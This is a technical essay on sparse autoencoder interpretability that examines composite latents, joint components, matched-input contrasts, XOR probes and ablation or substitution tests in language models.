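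The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. If tight sparsity creates molecules in small SAEs, allowing more active latents should make their directions match those of larger SAEs better. But when k rose to 128, persistence fell at all three Gemini sizes and at two of the three Nemotron sizes. Some of the larger SAEs still had a lower k, which may have reduced the number of matches. Peng and colleagues take the result to mean that k should grow with the dictionary. The a-prefix directions also became closer to perpendicular between 32,768 and 131,072 latents, with the median cosine falling from 0.144 to 0.008, but k also doubled.

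The activations also differ, since GPT-2's come from the middle of a language model, with one vector per token, whereas an embedding summarises a whole text. Peng and colleagues name activations inside language models as a natural next test. Chanin and colleagues studied such activations and found that absorption was more common in SAEs with about 65,000 latents than in those with about 16,000. It was less common when more latents were active, but they concluded that adjusting size and sparsity wasn't enough to remove it. Their results favour the view of Leask and colleagues, at least at those sizes.

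Each study uses a different dictionary as its standard. Leask and colleagues decompose large-SAE latents into directions like those of a small SAE, while Peng and colleagues decompose small-SAE latents into those of their largest SAE. Under Peng and colleagues' method, the largest SAE's own "ab" latent is 100% "ab" by construction, so the fit can't test whether that latent is atomic.

Fitting each dictionary's vectors with the other's would be more informative than fitting in one direction. With three colours and three shapes, all perpendicular, two part vectors rebuild "blue square" exactly, while two pair vectors explain at most 67% of "blue" and all nine explain only 83%. A clear difference like this would indicate which dictionary has the simpler units, but not which units the network uses.

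### Different seeds and different data

Finding the same composite across seeds is weak evidence for a real conjunction. Changing only the dictionary's seed leaves the network and the data unchanged, so any incentive to combine two parts remains. In the coloured-shapes experiments, many runs learned pairs that no part of the network used.

A composite's failure to recur is not strong evidence against a real conjunction either, because latents often fail to recur. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents trained on Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents, and SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew, and they doubt that absorption is the main cause. SAEs with a penalty on total activation strength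 agreed more, which fits the 94% overlap that Leask and colleagues found between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size.

A latent may also lack a counterpart because the two dictionaries divide up the same information differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Latents that almost never reappeared still lay in roughly the same subspace from run to run. For example, one SAE might have "blue" and "square" where another has "blue square" and "blue", and both pairs span the same plane. But the recurring subspace in GPT-2 has an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, so we can infer little about any particular latent from its recurrence.

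New training data is a better test, because it can change how often the parts occur together. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different mixtures of text, and 26% to 59% of the directions matched between mixtures. The median for directions found by PCA was 1%. Excluding latents with more than one possible partner lowered the SAE range only slightly, to 25% to 57%, so most of the matches were unambiguous. The mixtures differed in their sources, but two parts that usually occur together in one large collection of text probably do so in another.

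### An experiment that would decide it

To settle the dispute over size, researchers could train SAEs on a single layer of a language model, varying the number of latents and the number of active latents separately. They would train several seeds of each combination under both kinds of sparsity constraint. They would choose pairs of properties in advance and estimate each part's direction from inputs that contain only that part, so that no SAE serves as the standard. For each SAE, they would then record whether it has a composite latent for each pair and whether its latents for the parts still fire when both parts are present.

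If Leask and colleagues are right, composites should become more common as the dictionary grows, even when the SAE can use many active latents. If Peng and colleagues are right, composites should become more common at first and then be replaced by separate parts. This replacement should happen at smaller dictionary sizes when more latents may be active. The four layers with known answers proposed earlier would show whether the measurements can detect either pattern.

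A second set of SAEs would address the composite question more directly. The researchers would remove some of the inputs that contain both parts from the training data, until the parts occur together no more often than chance predicts. In cases 1 and 2, an SAE with enough latents and a suitable k should then tend to learn "blue" and "square" separately. In cases 3 and 4, every remaining blue square still contains the joint component, so a latent for it could still help the SAE reconstruct those inputs. That latent might point along w alone.

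## What matched inputs and linear probes reveal

Retraining dictionaries to look for a joint component takes a lot of compute. We can also measure w in the network's activations, without an SAE, if we can write inputs that contain both parts, each part alone, and neither. Training a linear probe for the combination is more common, but the results are easy to misread.

### The two-by-two contrast

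Suppose we want to know whether a language model has a joint component for "blue square". A two-by-two design pairs each colour with each shape and keeps everything else fixed:

| | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | She drew a blue square. | She drew a blue circle. |
| Red | She drew a red square. | She drew a red circle. |

Here "red circle" serves as "neither". The sentences have the same length, and the noun is always the fifth word. We record the activation at the noun, average it over many sentence openings ("She drew a", "He painted a" and so on), and compute

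w = h(blue square) − h(blue circle) − h(red square) + h(red circle)

Whatever the opening, the colour or the shape contributes by itself appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign, so it cancels. Only what depends on the combination remains. For example, the averages might be:

| Input | Average activation |
|---|---|
| Red circle | (0.2, 0.1, 0.3) |
| Blue circle | (1.2, 0.2, 0.3) |
| Red square | (0.1, 1.1, 0.4) |
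| Blue square | (1.1, 1.2, 0.9) |

Changing red to blue adds u = (1.0, 0.1, 0), and changing circle to square adds v = (−0.1, 1.0, 0.1). If the two changes added up, a blue square would give (1.1, 1.2, 0.4). It gives (1.1, 1.2, 0.9) instead, so w is (0, 0, 0.5), about half as long as u or v.

This helps interpret the remainders of decoder vectors, which could be noise, a missing part or a joint component. If the remainder of a "blue square" latent points in the same direction as w, it is probably a joint component, because a missing part that depends only on colour or only on shape would have cancelled out of w.

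### Noise and the choice of "neither"

Noise can make w look larger than it is. Let S be the typical distance between the activation for one input and the average for its kind. If each of the four averages uses n independent inputs, noise alone gives the estimate a length of about 2S/√n. With 100 inputs per kind, that is a fifth of S, which could easily be mistaken for a real effect. Using the same 100 openings for all four kinds reduces the noise, because each opening's own contribution cancels. We can also split the openings into two halves, estimate w in each, and take the dot product of the two estimates. Because the noise in the two halves is independent, the dot product on average equals the squared length of the real joint component, which is zero if there is none.

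The word at which w is measured also matters. Most language models process text from left to right, so the activation at "blue" can't depend on a later noun, and w is exactly zero there. The joint component can appear at the noun or after it.

A harder problem is that the red circle, our "neither" case, has a colour and a shape of its own. The contrast therefore mixes the joint components of all four combinations. Given "red square", for example, a model may partly represent the square in Moscow. That contribution enters the formula with a minus sign, so we would find a nonzero w even if the model represents blue squares as just blue plus square.

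Leaving out the adjective gives a more literal "neither", but it moves the noun and changes the word before it. A filler such as "plain" keeps the length the same but has a meaning of its own. It is better to use many colours and shapes. We subtract the average for each colour and the average for each shape from the average for their combination, then add the overall average. With ten colours and ten shapes, a joint component that only red squares have appears at 81% of its original size in the red-square cell and at −9% in the blue-square cell, which makes clear that it belongs to red squares.

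Even then, w contains everything that depends on the combination, which may include how familiar the phrase is ("blue square" is more familiar than "beige rhombus"). The contrast can separate cases 1 and 2 from cases 3 and 4, but it can't show what the model uses the joint component for.

### Why a probe for "blue and square" proves nothing

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates and answers "yes" if the sum is above a threshold. If such a probe detected blue squares without a single mistake, it would be natural to conclude that the network represents the conjunction. But suppose that u is (1, 0), v is (0, 1) and w is zero:

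| Input | Activation | x₁ + x₂ | Above 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | no |
| Blue only | (1, 0) | 1 | no |
| Square only | (0, 1) | 1 | no |
| Both | (1, 1) | 2 | yes |

The rule x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 detects the conjunction perfectly, although there is no joint component. The threshold combines the two parts, as the later neuron does in case 2. A rule like this exists whenever u and v are linearly independent, because we can then choose weights so that each part adds 1 to the weighted sum.

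This is consistent with the earlier result that a linear readout must use w to compute an AND, because that readout had to output exactly 0, 0, 0 and 1. A probe's sum can be 0, 1, 1 and 2, as long as the threshold falls between 1 and 2.

The probe can also do well when strengths vary. Suppose the strengths of blue and square are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each feature counts as present above 0.5. No straight line perfectly separates inputs with both features from the rest, but the rule x₁ + x₂ > 4/3 is still right on about 92% of inputs.

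### Why exclusive-or is different

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two properties is true when exactly one of them is present. If w is zero, the four average activations satisfy

h(both) + h(neither) = h(blue only) + h(square only)

Any weighted sum of the coordinates satisfies the same equation. An XOR probe needs both sums on the right to be above the threshold and both on the left to be below it, which is impossible. If the activations stay close to these averages, a probe can get at most three of the four kinds right, for example by detecting "blue or square". This gives 75% accuracy when all four kinds are equally common.

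If u, v and w are linearly independent, we can choose weights that give 1 for u, 1 for v and −2 for w. In cases 3 and 4, these weights give h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃, which is 1 for inputs that are only blue or only square and 0 for inputs that are both or neither. An XOR accuracy well above 75% on new inputs is therefore evidence of a joint component. It is a poor measure of the size of w, since even a tiny w can produce high accuracy if the activations vary little in that direction.

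A linear XOR probe can fail when the conjunction is genuine. In an earlier example, a blue square gave (1.5, 1.5) instead of (1, 1), and a later neuron responded only to the excess. The line from (0, 0) to (1.5, 1.5) crosses the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so no linear probe can separate the first pair of points from the second. The probe can therefore miss joint components that only strengthen or weaken the parts.

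### XORs that nobody expected

Another researcher had suggested that language models might linearly represent XORs that have no obvious use. Marks, an interpretability researcher, thought this was absurd and ran XOR probes on a language model in January 2024 to refute it. Newgas later proposed an explanation for the results.

Marks tested Llama 2 13B on short statements about which country a city is in. Some were true and some false, half contained "not", and each began with "Alice:" or "Bob:". Marks recorded the layer 14 activation at the final full stop, trained linear probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the rest. The probes for XORs had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, even for "Alice" XOR "not", though it is hard to think of a reason for the model to compute that combination. The result also held for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed",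 where the probe's target was "true" XOR "banana".

In a second, stricter version of the test, Marks subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from the activation of each negated statement, and subtracted the other statements' average from each of them. Probes could then no longer detect "not", but they could still detect its XOR with "Alice". If w were zero, "Alice" would shift the activation in the same way in both groups. The XOR requires opposite answers in the two groups, so no probe could beat 50%. The probes' success therefore means that the contribution of "Alice" changes when "not" is present. This version can also detect joint components like the one in the (1.5, 1.5) example.

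The reported accuracies are for held-out statements, so overfitting doesn't explain them, even though a probe with 5,120 coordinates could have fitted almost any labels on the training set of about 2,400 statements. The split between training and held-out statements did have a flaw, but it would tend to lower accuracy. Because the full set was balanced, if most training statements about India happened to be true, most held-out ones had to be false. This probably explains why some control probes scored below 50%.

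The result can't extend to every XOR when a model represents many properties. N properties have about 2ᴺ XORs, counting those of three or more properties. A reader of the post proved that linear probes can detect all of them only if the activation has at least roughly 2^(N/2) dimensions. With 5,120 dimensions, that allows at most 24 properties. A language model surely represents more than that, so probes can't detect most of the larger XORs, even if they can detect many of the pairwise ones.

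### Where the joint components might come from

The XOR may arise by accident from the model's many nonlinear operations on "Alice" and "not". Marks tested this by shuffling the entries of every weight matrix in the model. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but the XOR probe's accuracy no longer exceeded 75%. This seems to conflict with the earlier result that wide random layers yield readable ANDs. A commenter's small simulation suggests how both could be true. In its random networks, the XOR was readable only if the input contained many copies of each property. These copies strengthen the signal relative to the noise from everything else in the input, and a trained model may have many more of them than a shuffled one.

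Marks leaned towards a second explanation, that the model computes many useful features slightly correlated with the conjunction, and that a probe adds up these weak signals. The conjunction of "Alice" and "not" isn't obviously useful, unlike that of "first name Michael" and "last name Jordan", but among thousands of features, some might respond a little more to the pair than to its parts. Marks still found it surprising that weak signals would add up to almost perfect accuracy.

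Another commenter proposed that the model computes "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is present. Each attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among the words of a text, so any attention on "not" leaves less for "Alice". If "Alice" has 1 of 10 units of weight and "not" adds 2 units to the total, the share for "Alice" drops from 10% to 8.3%. Different heads would weaken "Alice" by different amounts, so its overall contribution would change direction as well as length. This would make w nonzero even though no component computes a conjunction.

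Under both explanations, the joint component is a by-product, but a third commenter thought it could be useful. Early layers don't have enough information to determine which combinations a text will require, so a model might compute many of them in advance and use only a few. If so, a joint component that nothing downstream uses on one set of prompts could be used on another, and case 3 would depend partly on which inputs we test. The commenter predicted that such XORs would disappear from models trained to be sparse.

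The strength of the XOR signal fits the by-product explanations somewhat better. When Marks ran PCA on the activations, "not" and "Alice" were visible in the first and third components, but their XOR appeared only from about the sixth component on. Newgas found a similar difference in the small network trained to compute ANDs. XOR can be read from its neurons as a side effect, but this takes weights of 6.7 to 13.3 on the neuron classes, compared with 2.7 to 4 for a single property.

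This difference also resolves a puzzle Marks raised. Suppose we train a probe for "Alice" only on statements without "not". In these statements, "Alice" and the XOR always have the same value, so the probe will use both directions. When "not" is present, the XOR has the opposite value from "Alice". If both directions were equally strong, they would cancel and the probe would be no better than chance. But if the XOR has relative strength s, and the probe weights each direction by its strength, the score only falls from 1 + s² to 1 − s². For s = 0.5, it falls from 1.25 to 0.75, and the probe still works. In Marks's data, probes for truth transferred well from Alice's statements to Bob's but less well from plain statements to negated ones.

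### How common are they?

Two informal attempts to repeat the result had less success. One commenter used a different model and 100,000 product reviews that began with "Alice" or "Bob". Probes for the name and for the review's sentiment were over 90% accurate, but the XOR probe reached at most 75%, which is what we would expect without a joint component. The commenter called these results preliminary. Another group studied Pythia 70M, a much smaller model, and found accuracies above 75% only in the last layer at 16,000 steps into training. The effect may depend on the size of the model or on how varied the texts are. Marks's statements were short and nearly identical in form, which keeps the noise low and makes even a small w easy to find.

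Still, Llama 2 13B has joint components for at least some pairs that nobody expects it to use, so a nonzero w for "blue square" is weak evidence of a genuine conjunction. A better test would compare the size of w for "blue square", relative to the lengths of u and v, with the same measure for many arbitrary pairs in the same layer. If the joint component for "blue square" is no larger than the one for "Alice" and "not", we have no reason to think that it developed in training because it was useful.

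### What a probe can read and what the model uses

The gap between what can be decoded and what the model uses also exists for single properties. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured it for a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They gave factual statements to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. They then ranked the 16,384 latents of an SAE by how closely each decoder vector aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each latent. The top 100 latents of the two rankings had 12 in common, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but the other 88 latents most aligned with the probe were not among the 100 to which the answer was most sensitive.

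Tiwari and colleagues next removed groups of latents from the activations. Removing 16 latents that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing latents that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. But removing the probe-only latents shifted the probe's output by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared ones.

Part of this difference comes from the method, which selected the shared latents partly for their influence on the answer. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, the difference was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%. The shift in the probe's output is more informative, because it shows that a direction can have a large effect on a probe and a much smaller one on the model. We should expect at least as large a gap for a conjunction, since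 an AND probe can succeed when there is no joint component.

### When an adjective switches off a noun's latents

Another way to compare matched inputs is to look at which SAE latents they activate. If a network stores parts separately and its SAE has a latent for each, then adding "yellow" to "shovel" should activate latents for yellow and leave those for shovel active. Bolik and colleagues found that their toy networks mostly behaved this way, and they also tested language models. They built 200 noun phrases with up to five adjectives each, placed them in the sentence "This is a …", and recorded which latents were active on the noun.

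Adding adjectives to a bare noun typically deactivated 20% to 60% of the latents that were active for the noun alone. The first adjective caused the largest loss, and going from one adjective to five raised the total loss by about 20 percentage points. Losses were smaller in early layers and approached 50% in deep layers even with one adjective. The pattern was broadly similar in Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The GPT-2 result is less informative because its SAEs allow a fixed number of active latents, so each newly active latent must replace another.

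To investigate whether the model represents a yellow shovel as less of a shovel, Bolik and colleagues looked at the pre-activations, the values that the encoder computes before it sets some of them to zero. They focused on lost latents that had been active in an earlier layer. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of these were near zero on the noun and few were clearly negative. In Mistral 7B, almost all were negative, and GPT-2 showed no clear pattern.

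These differences may come partly from the SAEs. The Gemma SAEs switch a latent off unless its pre-activation exceeds a learned threshold, and "near zero" meant within that threshold of zero. For Mistral, it meant within 0.1. The Mistral SAE uses an ordinary ReLU, so an inactive latent can't have a positive pre-activation, and any value below −0.1 counted as negative. In the GPT-2 SAEs, a latent can have a clearly positive pre-activation and still be inactive because others are stronger. Such a latent is neither near zero nor negative, which might explain the missing pattern.

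Bolik and colleagues considered two explanations for the lost latents. The first is interference, in which the added directions happen to lower the pre-activations of existing latents. They simulated this by adding random decoder vectors to the noun's activation. In the Gemma models, this caused similar losses in some early and middle layers but didn't reproduce the increase with depth. The second is absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one. They doubt that absorption is the main cause, because the Gemma SAEs have a nested design that reduces it, yet they lost latents at rates similar to those of SAEs without this design. However, those other SAEs were trained on different language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the design's effect.

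A lost latent doesn't have to mean that the activation has changed in any way beyond the addition of "yellow". Suppose shovel adds (1, 0), yellow adds (0, 1) and w is zero. An SAE has a "shovel" latent with the encoder ReLU(h₁ − 0.5·h₂ − 0.6):

| Input | Activation | Pre-activation | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | −0.6 | 0 |
| Shovel | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Yellow | (0, 1) | −1.1 | 0 |
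| Yellow shovel | (1, 1) | −0.1 | 0 |
| Two-by-two contrast | (0, 0) | 0 | −0.4 |

The latent switches off for a yellow shovel, although the shovel coordinate is still 1 and a later neuron that reads that coordinate would respond as before. The last row applies the two-by-two contrast to each column. The latent's contrast is −0.4, an interaction that comes entirely from the encoder's threshold. We should therefore compute the contrast from activations or pre-activations, never from latent values.

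The encoder is linear up to the pre-activations, so the contrast of a latent's four average pre-activations is exactly e·w, where e is the latent's encoder direction. Bolik and colleagues compared only two of the four kinds of phrase, such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel". The same measurements on "yellow shovel", "plain shovel", "yellow bucket" and "plain bucket" would show why the "shovel" latent disappears. A contrast near zero would mean that yellow lowers the pre-activation by the same amount for any noun, so only the SAE's code has changed. A clearly negative contrast would mean that the network itself represents "shovel" differently when the shovel is yellow.

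## What happens when the parts are removed or swapped

A joint component can be a by-product, so finding w in the activations doesn't show that the model's output depends on it. We can test this by changing an activation while the model runs and measuring the effect on the output. For a composite latent, we can replace its contribution with the directions of its parts, then compare the outputs for inputs with both parts, each part alone, and neither.

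### The substitution test

Suppose a "blue square" latent fires with strength f and has decoder vector d. Fitting the parts' directions to d, as in the tests of decoder geometry, gives d = c₁u + c₂v + r, where r is the remainder. The substitution test replaces the latent's contribution f·d with the fitted parts:

h′ = h − f·d + f·(c₁u + c₂v) = h − f·r

The test subtracts only the remainder from h and leaves everything else in place, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. If we gave the model the SAE's reconstruction instead, we would also lose any behaviour that depends on the reconstruction error, and we couldn't tell that loss from one caused by removing a joint component.

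Suppose a prompt describes a game in which only a blue square wins, and then names an object. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. We record the logit of "wins" minus the logit of "loses". For a blue square this difference is 3.0, and it falls to −1.9 when we delete the composite's contribution. If substitution gives 2.8, the parts' directions preserve 96% of what deletion removes. If it gives −1.0, they preserve only 18%, so the model's output depends on something in the remainder.

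The deletion is a necessary check. If deleting the whole contribution changes nothing, it is no surprise that the behaviour survives substitution.

If the joint component lies in the plane of u and v, as in the earlier (1.5, 1.5) example, the test subtracts nothing. We can avoid this by subtracting the w measured on matched inputs.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, ran a similar test on GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". The researchers replaced the outputs of groups of attention heads with the average output plus three vectors, one for the name that appears once, one for the repeated name and one for the order of the names. These sums have no joint component for, say, a particular name in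 a particular position, and the researchers concluded that they were sufficient for the task. In a second test they removed the three vectors and kept the average and the rest of the output, where any joint components would be. They concluded that the vectors were necessary. But both tests average their scores over many names, so a joint component for one pair of names would hardly affect the results.

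### The interaction contrast

The substitution test shows whether the model needs more than the parts, but not whether its output depends on their combination. For that we apply the two-by-two contrast to the output y instead of the activation:

y(blue square) − y(blue circle) − y(red square) + y(red circle)

The contrast is zero if colour and shape affect the output independently. The table gives invented logit differences for four possible outcomes. In the two rows where the contrast is zero, the game has a different rule, under which colour and shape count separately.

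| Red circle | Blue circle | Red square | Blue square | Contrast | Blue square after substitution | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.9 | Case 1, or case 3 if the activation has a joint component |
| −2.0 | −1.5 | −1.7 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 | Case 2 |
| −2.0 | −1.5 | −1.7 | 3.0 | 4.2 | −1.0 | Case 4 |
| −2.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.3 | None; a part is probably missing from the list |

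The second row would also fit a network that has a joint component but ignores it and builds the conjunction later from the parts.

In a large network the answer may lie between cases 2 and 4, and the two tests together give a measure of where. Let y* be the output for a blue square after we remove w. Then

contrast = [y(blue square) − y*] + [y* − y(blue circle) − y(red square) + y(red circle)]

The first bracket is what the model loses without the joint component. The second bracket is the contrast that remains, which later layers must produce from the separate parts. If the substitution removes exactly w, the 4.2 in the table splits into 0.2 + 4.0 in case 2 and 4.0 + 0.2 in case 4.

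### Why the layer matters

We can't distinguish case 2 from case 4 by deleting "blue" in an early layer and checking whether the model still recognises blue squares. The network computes w from the parts, so if "blue" is missing before that computation, w never appears.

In the earlier example of case 4, deleting blue in an earlier layer changes a blue square's activation from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 0), and the neuron that reads h₃ falls from 1 to 0. If we delete only the blue direction at the SAE's layer, we get (0, 1, 1) and the neuron's response stays at 1. In case 2, the response falls to 0 either way. Changing the input has the same effect as deleting a part in an earlier layer, so the output contrast alone can't separate cases 2 and 4.

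### Removing subsets of sixteen latents

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala measured interactions between SAE latents on a much larger scale. They tested how well the effects of single latents predict their joint effect. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and word position, kept some of their contributions and removed the others. As in the substitution test, they left everything else in place, including the reconstruction error. They then recorded a score for the model's behaviour, usually a difference between two logits.

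Let g(S) be the score when the model keeps the subset S of the 16 latents. An additive model of g has a constant and one number for each latent:

a₁(S) = θ₀ + the sum of θᵢ over all latents i in S

A pairwise model a₂ adds one more number for each pair in S. The additivity residual is the share of the variation in g that the best model of order r can't explain:

SAR_r = E[(g(S) − a_r(S))²] / Var[g(S)]

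The average is over all subsets, with each latent equally likely to be kept or removed. There are 65,536 subsets of 16 latents, so Ma and colleagues sampled 384 for each prompt, fitted the models to 256 of them and tested the predictions on the other 128.

The interaction contrast is part of this measure. For two latents i and j, let Δᵢⱼ be the average contrast over all choices of the other latents. Then

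SAR₁ − SAR₂ = (sum of Δᵢⱼ² over all pairs) / (16·Var[g(S)])

A perfect AND of two latents has scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a contrast of 1 and a variance of 3/16. SAR₁ is therefore 1/3, which means an additive model can explain two thirds of the variation even though the response is purely a conjunction. If 14 other latents each add 1 to the score independently, SAR₁ drops to about 0.017, so a small residual doesn't rule out a strong conjunction between two of the latents.

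Ma and colleagues tested 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, and the median residual was positive in all of them. In the controls, where the score was a linear function of the activation, the median was zero to within rounding error. The controls are a good check of the method, though some residual would be expected in any nonlinear network. In the main comparison, of six behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the medians ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so additive models explained about 92% to 98% of the variation.

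Pair terms accounted for much of what the additive model missed. The average rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of held-out subsets rose from 0.9782 with the additive model to 0.9959 with the pairwise model, and it improved in all 18 combinations of network and behaviour. Replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen three-latent terms gave worse predictions in every combination, so the gain didn't come only from having more parameters.

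Residuals were usually lower in later layers. On a name-copying task, the residual in Mistral fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24. We would expect this drop if fewer nonlinear steps remain after a later layer. In Llama, however, the residual on the same task rose slightly.

### Are SAE latents better units than arbitrary mixtures?

To test whether the low residuals depended on the SAE, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them that span the same subspace and have the same total. The SAE's latents had the lower median residual in all 18 combinations. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, the median was 0.0218, compared with 0.1196 for the mixtures. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.0646 compared with 0.0656 for a number-comparison task in the same model.

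This is evidence that SAE latents are closer to separate causal units than random mixtures are. But some of the gap may arise because keeping only a mixture can give a latent a negative strength, which never happens in normal use. For example, with three latents, one allowed rotation has a mixture that contains −1/3 of the first latent and 2/3 of each of the others. Keeping only this mixture gives a latent a negative strength.

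A more basic limit is that the comparison can't distinguish dictionary artifacts from genuine conjunctions when the latents are composite. The experiment keeps or removes a "blue square" latent as a whole, so it never separates the parts from any joint component.

An artifact can even have a lower residual than atomic latents. In case 2, separate latents for blue and square have a residual of 1/3, as calculated above. A single composite latent has a residual of zero, because removing it switches the response off. A low residual therefore isn't evidence that the latents are atomic.

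One could adapt the method by dividing the composite's contribution into three pieces: the fitted blue direction, the fitted square direction and the remainder. The pieces add up to the original contribution, so keeping all three leaves the activation unchanged. With the other latents fixed, there are only eight subsets to test. In case 2, the remainder would have almost no effect, and the blue and square pieces would have a strong pair term. In case 4, removing the remainder would eliminate the response even with both parts in place. If the reader depends on the parts as well as w, the remainder would also have pair terms with them. Dividing the contribution at random into three pieces of the same lengths would provide a baseline.

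### Interactions without a conjunction

Even a large interaction between the parts may have a cause other than a conjunction, such as normalisation. In the earlier example of a layer that rescales activations to length 1, an output that uses only h₁, which represents colour, has a contrast of 0.71 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −0.29.

Saturation can have the same effect. Suppose a model chooses between "yes" and "no", and colour and shape each add 2.2 to the logit difference in favour of "yes". If the probability of "yes" starts at 50%, either property alone raises it to 90% and both together raise it to about 99%. The contrast is 0 for the logit difference but about −0.31 for the probability. Using logit differences avoids this problem at the output, but neurons and attention heads inside the network can saturate too.

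Many studies remove components and report the damage instead of the responses. The two are related by

contrast = damage without blue + damage without square − damage without both

where damage is how far the response to a blue square falls. The table applies this to some simple mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Response to neither / blue only / square only / both | Contrast | Damage without blue / square / both |
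|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add up | 0 / 1 / 1 / 2 | 0 | 1 / 1 / 2 |
| Conjunction | 0 / 0 / 0 / 1 | 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Low threshold: ReLU(a + b − 0.5) | 0 / 0.5 / 0.5 / 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 / 1 / 1.5 |
| Response can't exceed 1.5 | 0 / 1 / 1 / 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 1.5 |
| Either part is enough | 0 / 1 / 1 / 1 | −1 | 0 / 0 / 1 |

Removing both parts of a conjunction does less damage than the sum of the two separate removals, because removing either part already switches off the response. If either part alone is enough to produce the response, removing both does more damage than that sum. The two cases are easy to mix up because "more than the sum of the parts" sounds like a description of a conjunction.

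*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studies Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. It builds on a companion study that removed 20 pairs of SAE latents, each pair related to the same biological pathway. The median effect of removing both latents in a pair was 0.74 times the sum of their individual effects, and no pair had a joint effect larger than the sum. For eight groups of three latents, the joint effect averaged about 0.59 times the sum and exceeded it in only 7 of 5,000 measurements. Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy and concludes that the model has no logical gates that need several latents at once.

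The results show that the effects don't add up, but the second conclusion doesn't follow. A perfect AND has a ratio of 0.5 for two latents and 1/3 for three, so conjunctions would also produce ratios below 1. The low-threshold neuron in the table has a ratio of 0.75, close to the measured value, though it responds to each part alone. Overlapping information that saturates a later response is another possible cause. The study also measured effects on latents in later layers, and an SAE's own threshold can create an interaction that isn't in the activations.

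Smaller interventions don't solve the problem. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine combinations of model and behaviour, which shows that it depends partly on the size of the disturbance. But this test can also miss a real conjunction. The neuron ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) falls from 1 to 0.5 if we remove half of blue, to 0.5 if we remove half of square, and to 0 if we remove half of both, so the effects are exactly additive.

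### Backup components

When some components of a network are removed, others that did little before can also take over. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied this in GPT-2 small with the same Mary-and-John task. Three attention heads copy the correct name to the output. Removing all three lowers the logit difference between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads take over, and the direct contribution of these backup heads to the output rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each group separately, as we would expect when either group is nearly enough on its own.

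The substitution test could miss a genuine conjunction. If we remove w, later components might rebuild "blue square" from the parts that remain. Attention heads could also copy "blue" again from its earlier position in the sentence. The behaviour would then survive, and we would conclude that w is unnecessary, although the model normally uses it.

Gong and colleagues prove that a completely inactive backup can look the same as an irrelevant component until one removes the part it backs up. They therefore measure the effect of removing each head, both in the intact model and with the main heads already removed, and look for heads whose effect grows. This method separated the eight known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

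They also tested whether normalisation caused the result by fixing the normalisation factors at their values from the unmodified run. The score rose to 0.983, and the known backups kept about 80% of their growth. We could fix these factors in the substitution test too, to rule out normalisation as the cause of a loss.

To measure what the backups contribute, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads again but held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The same method would work for a composite latent. We would remove w, hold the suspected backups at their original outputs, and let the components that normally read w respond freely. This requires knowing which components normally read w.

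Accuracy is a poor measure for such experiments because a model can lose much of its preference for the right answer and still choose it. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found that removing one name-related latent from GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by about 0.7, from an average of 3.73. Removing 15 such latents at once still left 98% of the answers correct. This may be partly because other parts of the model compensated, but if each latent responds mainly to one name, most of the 15 would have been inactive on any given prompt.

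### Swapping one direction

Instead of removing something, one can patch it, replacing it with its value from another input. To patch along a direction v of length 1, we take an activation h, measure how far h and the activation h′ from the other input extend along v, and add the difference:

patched h = h + (v·h′ − v·h)·v

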